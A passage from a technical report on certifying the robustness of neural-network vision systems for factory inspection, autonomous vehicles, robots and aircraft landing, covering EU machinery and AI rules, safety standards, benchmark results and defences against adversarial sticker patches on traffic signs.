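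A long conveyor between the camera and the ejector gives each check more time but doesn't raise the number of images a GPU can process. A two-second check would still need ten GPUs. A better arrangement is to divert the parts that fail the fast check and run a slower check on them with a second GPU. With 3,600 diverted parts an hour, that GPU would have one second for each. Linear bounds might finish in that time for a small network, but branch and bound would not.

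### When inspection becomes a safety function

In quality control, a missed defect costs money. Other cameras protect people, for instance by stopping a press when a hand comes near or by checking a hoist rope for broken wires. European law treats these two uses differently.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, an AI system fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or to property. Quality control unrelated to safety doesn't count. A system without a safety function can still be a safety component if its failure endangers people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently. Saving gas is not a safety function, but the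 software is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. Purely financial loss doesn't count as danger.

A camera that sorts out scratched bottle caps is therefore ordinary quality control. The case is less clear for a camera that checks brake castings for cracks, because a missed crack could kill someone. The camera is probably still not a safety component of the brake, since the definition covers components of a product and the camera stays in the factory. The brake's maker remains responsible for the brake's safety.

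### The Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an outside assessment for six categories of product, according to a European Parliament summary. One category, quoted in IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, covers safety components that rely on machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is at least partly "self-evolving". Another is machinery with such systems built in. The Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) confirm that manufacturers of these products must involve a notified body (an independent assessor), whereas makers of some other listed machinery can declare conformity themselves if they fully apply the relevant standards. For machinery with a built-in system, only that system needs the outside assessment, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified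 Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026).

It is unclear whether a certified network is "self-evolving". Its weights are fixed, because changing them would void its certificates. The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that most deployed models have fixed weights too, but its *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* suggests that pre-trained models may still count as self-evolving if they show adaptive behaviour in operation. Intertek has a commercial interest in a broad reading, but manufacturers' associations also complained that the meaning was unsettled. They asked for a delay of at least two years for the AI provisions, then dropped the request in early 2026. The official guide doesn't settle the matter yet. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported in November 2026 that four chapters were out,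 but the draft on AI safety functions still lacked full approval.

The Digital Omnibus also took machinery out of the part of the AI Act whose high-risk requirements apply directly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, a manufacturer now needs one conformity assessment instead of two. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers face what Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* calls an "uncomfortable planning window" of about 18 months. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change because workers can die when such systems fail. The new requirements have to reflect Article 15 of the AI Act and, like it, might not demand a mathematical proof.

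### Functional-safety standards

Engineers who design safety functions usually work with functional-safety standards such as the IEC 61508 series, which covers electrical and programmable systems. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) discusses how that series applies to AI, but it is a technical report and sets no requirements.

A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set them. *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, describes a first part that covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard an AI system. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

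A conventional safeguard is probably easier for a small manufacturer. If a light curtain stops the press whenever a hand comes near, the worker's safety doesn't depend on the network or its certificates.

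## Autonomous navigation

A camera that helps steer a vehicle typically delivers 30 frames a second, so the onboard computer has 33 milliseconds for both a prediction and its check, compared with about 200 on a production line. Swami's compact classifier would use about 11 milliseconds on a Jetson board, leaving 22 for the check. Interval bounds might not fit, because the similar times given earlier come from an A100, a far more powerful processor. Randomized smoothing has time for only three sequential passes, which is too few, so a Lipschitz certificate suits this limit best.

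Abstention is also harder to handle on the road. A camera at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 images an hour. If 99% of them receive a certificate, 1,080 do not, which is one every 3.3 seconds on average, and nobody can review them in time. The car needs an automatic fallback, such as keeping the last estimate for a few frames, relying on radar or slowing down. That works for isolated frames, but consecutive frames look alike, so missing certificates probably come in runs. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres during a run of one second.

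### Certificates for angles, boxes and maps

A predicted class either changes or stays the same. A steering angle shifts slightly with almost any change to the image, so its certificate has to state a range:

l ≤ f(x′) ≤ u for every x′ in the perturbation set

The verifier computes l and u, the lower and upper limits on the predicted angle, in the same way as limits on a class score. The developer decides how wide a range the vehicle can tolerate. On labelled images, the developer can also compare both limits with the correct angle to get a worst-case error. At run time the correct angle is unknown, so only the range is available.

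Intersection over union (IoU) is the usual measure of how well a predicted box around a pedestrian or car matches the true box. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and a verifier proves that each edge of the predicted box is within 5 pixels of the true edge. In the worst case, the predicted box is too small on every side, measuring 90 by 40 pixels. Its IoU is then 3,600/5,000, or 0.72, which is above the minimum of 0.5 that many benchmarks require. For a distant car whose true box is 20 by 10 pixels, the same 5-pixel limits do not guarantee any overlap, because the predicted box could shrink to zero height.

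For a planner that has to steer around an object, the outermost position of each edge may matter more than overlap, since a box that is too small leaves part of the object outside. The certificate must also show that the detector still reports the object.

Segmentation networks label every pixel in an image as road, vehicle, person and so on. A certificate for such a network lists the pixels whose label can't change. A high share of certified pixels can be misleading. If 99% of a 1,920-by-1,080 image is certified, the remaining 1% is 20,736 pixels, enough to cover two pedestrians of 50 by 150 pixels each. Evaluators should therefore count the pixels in the vehicle's path separately.

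### Steering with a tilted camera

Yang and colleagues, whose training method for rotations appeared earlier, also applied it to driving. They used road photographs from the online school Udacity, at 66 by 200 pixels in colour, and a small network designed by Nvidia that predicts the steering angle. The perturbation set contained all rotations of up to 2° either way, as a slightly tilted camera might produce. Their loss penalises the squared distance of both limits from the correct angle y:

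L = κ · (f(x_θ) − y)² + (1 − κ) · [(l − y)² + (u − y)²]

As before, x_θ is the image at a random angle, and l and u cover a narrow range around it. The table compares the network trained with these bounds to two trained without them, one of them with dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting.

| Training | Average error | Average worst-case error | Average certified range |
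|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
| Ordinary with dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
| Certified | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

The angle can only lie between −90° and 90°, so a range of 180° gives no information. The ordinary networks may be stable, but interval bounds can't prove it. Certified training cut the range to 5.43° and was also more accurate than ordinary training without dropout. Yang and colleagues present this as a rare case in which certification improved accuracy, and they attribute it to reduced overfitting. However, the ordinary network trained with dropout had an error about half a degree lower than the certified network's.

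The certified network's worst-case error is close to its ordinary error plus half the certified range (5.36 + 2.72 = 8.08). Most of the remaining error would therefore occur even with a perfectly level camera. The check took 0.11 seconds per image on an A100, longer than three frames last, so it is better suited to testing before release than to use on the road.

### Camera motion in MetaRoom

When a camera moves forward, nearby objects shift more than distant ones and uncover what was behind them, so no formula can produce the new image from the old one alone. The MetaRoom dataset solves this problem with dense three-dimensional scans of indoor scenes, from which a program can render the view from any camera position.

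Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* that Hanjiang Hu and others, who built the dataset, have used it for randomized smoothing. One version adds noise to the camera's position and takes the vote over the resulting views, while the other adds noise to the pixels. A moving robot would need a scan of its surroundings to produce the views for the first version, since it has only one real image at each moment.

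MetaRoom is also the source of a benchmark for exact verifiers, described in Ladner and colleagues' report on VNN-COMP 2026. Its networks have four or six convolutional layers and sort images of 32 by 56 pixels into 20 classes. For each camera movement, the benchmark gives the lowest and highest value of every pixel, and the verifier must prove that the predicted class stays the same for all images within those limits. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 cases, proving 93 and finding counterexamples for six.

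The movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, or 0.00025° of rotation. A robot at walking pace, about one metre a second, moves 3.3 centimetres between frames, over 3,000 times as far. The six counterexamples at such distances may not be pictures that a camera could take, because the limits treat every pixel separately and so allow combinations of pixel values that no camera position produces.

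### Stickers on traffic signs

A sticker on a sign changes only a few pixels, but changes them completely, so a certified radius that limits how much each pixel can change doesn't protect against it. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses PatchCleanser, an existing defence that covers parts of the image with blank squares. The paper assumes a square patch over 2.4% of the image, which is 5 by 5 pixels in a 32 by 32 image. A grid of 36 masks, each 9 by 9 pixels, ensures that at least one mask hides the entire patch, wherever it is.

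The defence first classifies the image under each of 36 masks and accepts the label if it is the same for all of them. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose label differs from the majority label and adds every other mask in turn. If the label never changes, the defence returns that label. If no mask passes this test, it returns the majority label.

To certify a clean image, the program tests all 666 single masks and pairs of masks. If every test gives the correct label, the defence will return the correct label for any patch of the given size that an attacker adds. The mask that hides the patch still gives the correct label, alone or with any second mask, because the visible pixels are unchanged. If another mask gives a wrong label, the second round rejects it, because one of the added masks hides the patch and gives the correct label.

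This proof almost never succeeded for ordinary classifiers on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 43 kinds of sign. A mask over the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the digits. A five-layer network misclassified about 3% of images when the mask was at the border, but between 50% and 59% with each of the four central masks, and none of the 651 speed-limit images was certified. Saxena and colleagues retrained the classifiers on images covered by random pairs of the same masks, with extra weight on the centre. The table gives results on 2,000 test images.

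| Classifier | Training | Standard accuracy, no defence | Standard accuracy, defence | Certified accuracy | Patch attack, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network | ordinary | 97.9% | 93.8% | 1.7% | 72.8% |
| Five-layer network | with masks | 97.3% | 93.2% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50 | with masks | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

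The gain in certified accuracy is large, and a small team could achieve it, because the researchers fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-50 on a single T4 GPU in Google Colab. They report a loss of 2.4 points of standard accuracy for this network, but that figure compares two defended systems. Compared with an ordinary, undefended ResNet-50, the loss is 5.5 points. The 85.7% accuracy under attack is probably optimistic, since the attack targeted the classifier without the defence. The researchers also used only digital patches and trained each network only once.

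The overlap argument also shows a limit on what training can achieve here. If "30" and "80" differ only within a 5-by-5 area of the picture, no classifier can have correct certificates for both.

The defence is also slow. At the speed Dhar and colleagues measured for a ResNet-50 on larger images, 666 passes would take about three seconds, or roughly one second when adjusted for the smaller images. The defence can stop after 36 passes if their labels all agree, but even those would take around 54 milliseconds unless they ran at the same time. Certifying each image as it arrives is also of little use, because Zhou and colleagues proved that a successful patch always removes the image's certificate under such defences. The 60% is therefore best read as a pre-release test result, showing the share of signs that the defended system would read correctly whatever sticker was on them.

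Per-pixel proofs for traffic signs have been less successful. VNN-COMP 2026 included three networks for the same dataset with weights restricted to +1 and −1, a format for low-power computers. The most accurate classified 96.45% of unaltered German signs correctly. Across 45 cases, no program proved any, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36. The radii ranged from 1 to 15, apparently in grey levels.

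### Detecting objects and runways

An autonomous car or aircraft first has to find the sign or runway in the image. Object detectors such as YOLO propose hundreds of boxes, which makes them harder to verify than classifiers. The VNN-COMP benchmark uses a much smaller YOLO that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, and a case counts as proved if at least one box still identifies the object with enough confidence. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 cases. Full-size detectors commonly take images of 640 by 640 pixels, which have about 150 times as many pixels.

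*LipSSD* (2026), a study of detectors with limited Lipschitz constants, summarises certified work on object detection. One group has bounded the worst-case IoU for detectors that look for a single object, but such proofs do not yet extend to large detectors and datasets. Another approach, median smoothing, runs the detector on many copies of an image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and takes the median position of each edge. An image change of Euclidean length r can move the median no further than the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) percentiles of the original positions. If r is half of σ, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. Running the detector so many times makes this method hard to use where a quick answer matters. *LipSSD* itself reports robustness against attacks but offers no certificate.

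For aircraft, several groups have chosen statistical guarantees. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, some of them at Airbus, fine-tuned two versions of YOLO to find runways and then enlarged the predicted boxes (*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, 2025). In conformal prediction, the developer measures on held-out images how much each box would have to grow to contain the true runway. With 1,000 such images and an accepted risk of 10%, enlarging new boxes by the 901st smallest of these amounts is enough. The guarantee holds on average for new images of the same kind, but not in unfamiliar weather or under attack.

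*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and Carneiro, 2025) describes a system that checks its output for contradictions while it runs. A network locates known points on the runway and estimates its uncertainty about each, and the software calculates the aircraft's position from these points. A method borrowed from satellite navigation then rejects outputs whose points are inconsistent with one another. This can catch errors that a robustness certificate would pass, such as one badly placed runway corner, but it may miss errors that are consistent with one another. Robustness has also been formally verified for networks that locate such points, in work by Kouvaros and others mentioned in *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents a dataset for landing systems.

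### A guaranteed position from known markings

Runway markings have standard shapes, so software can work out where the camera must be without a neural network. *Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) divides all possible camera positions and angles into small regions and calculates in advance every pixel that the marking could light up from each region. When an image arrives, the program discards each region whose calculated pixels don't include all the lit ones, then uses the corners of the marking to narrow down the rest. The true position must lie in what remains. The method therefore guarantees that its result is correct as well as stable, which no certificate for a trained classifier can do.

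The result always contained the true position in 100 simulated landing images of 200 by 200 pixels and 138 real images of a road sign. For the runway number "30", the program narrowed 5,979 regions down to about 42, and the final result filled 0.16% of the original space. This percentage can make the result seem more precise than it is, because the space has six dimensions (three for position and three for angle) and shrinking each to 34% of its range is enough to reduce the volume to 0.16%.

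Processing took 2.1 to 3.4 seconds per image on a laptop processor, though the researchers expect faster code and a GPU to reduce this time. The proof assumes that the marking is clearly visible, that the camera detects its edges reliably, and that noise affects no more than a set number of pixels (1% in the road-sign test). Fog could break these assumptions, and the proof provides no way to detect when that happens.

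### Training a robot to react less to camera shifts

Huang and colleagues studied a robot arm whose fixed camera may drift by up to 1° and 1 millimetre. Bounds for the whole system would be too loose because the images pass through a large pre-trained network. The researchers left that network unchanged, compressed its output to 32 numbers, and measured how far small camera shifts usually move those numbers. During training, they passed a set of that size through the small network that chooses the arm's movements and penalised the width of the output set.

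They then tested 200 starting situations, each with one random camera shift, and recorded the largest change in the arm's commands for each. The second-largest of the 200 results is a limit that should hold for 99% of new cases. The median limit over three training runs was 0.111 with the new method, 0.138 with adversarial training and 0.191 with ordinary fine-tuning.

The limit applies to random camera shifts and doesn't rule out a rare bad one. The certified part also has a gap, since no proof covers the large image network. Even after the new training, the computed set was typically 16 times as wide as the largest deviation an attack could find. The method produced an arm with an adequate success rate on only three of ten tasks, compared with one for ordinary training.

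### From a stable frame to a safe journey

A certificate for each frame limits the error in that frame, but errors can add up across frames. Suppose perception errors push a car sideways by 1 centimetre per frame, always in the same direction. A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres to spare on each side. At 30 frames a second, it starts to leave the lane in under three seconds.

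A real car also corrects its course. If the controller removes 5% of the deviation d in every frame, then

d_next = 0.95 · d + e, with |e| ≤ 1 cm

and the deviation can never exceed 1/0.05, or 20 centimetres, from a centred start. With errors of up to 5 centimetres the limit is a metre, and the proof of lane-keeping fails. Closed-loop verification makes this kind of calculation for the perception network, the controller and the vehicle's motion together. It shows how small the error per frame has to be, which a certificate alone can't.

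Every deviation changes what the camera sees, so the proof needs a limit on the error at every position the vehicle might reach, including those with no test photographs. One solution is a second network that generates the camera image from the vehicle's position. VNN-COMP includes such a system for an aircraft on a taxiway. Its inputs are the distance from the centre line, the heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Verification is easy with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and nine programs settled all 60 cases. The programs checked whether the controller stays close to a simpler linear model, which helps in analysing the full loop. The proofs hold only for images that the generator can produce, and real taxiways may look different.

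A closed-loop proof may also be only as good as the rule it checks. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the robotaxi company Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, adds that one car was filmed trying to pass a police traffic break. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026).

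An image certificate would probably not have covered these failures. Cones and barriers change a picture by far more than two grey levels, and a car is supposed to react to them. If the network had consistently overlooked the cones, its wrong output would still have been certified as stable. If it had recognised them and the planning software had still chosen the closed lane, the fault would have been in software the certificate does not cover. The certificate could have helped only if slight noise or blur had hidden cones that the system otherwise recognised, but repeated incidents in work zones suggest a more systematic weakness. Closed-loop verification could in principle check the rule "never enter a closed lane", but it would need a model of the many ways crews close lanes.

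### What the rules for cars and aircraft ask for

The main document on AI safety for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. It supplements existing standards for faults in electronics and for functions that perform badly without a fault. The manufacturer has to build a reasoned safety case for the AI system. Certificates could be part of the evidence, but conformity doesn't depend on proving robustness at a particular radius.

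*IPC Project ForMuLA* describes a joint study by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on formal methods, which are techniques for mathematically proving properties of software. The study looked for ways to use them in "learning assurance", EASA's term for evidence that developers trained a model properly. Collins Aerospace also contributed a VNN-COMP benchmark with networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components from sensor readings. Seven programs settled all 62 cases, but the networks have at most 800 inputs and don't process images.

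The study explores options and imposes no duties, and EASA's formal rules are still proposals. In November 2025 the agency published its first proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, and opened it to comments for three months, according to Unmanned Airspace. The proposal gives technical guidance in line with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) explains that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to specific areas of aviation. Both proposals cover only AI that assists people or works with them, so they would not cover a system that lands an aircraft with no pilot in charge.
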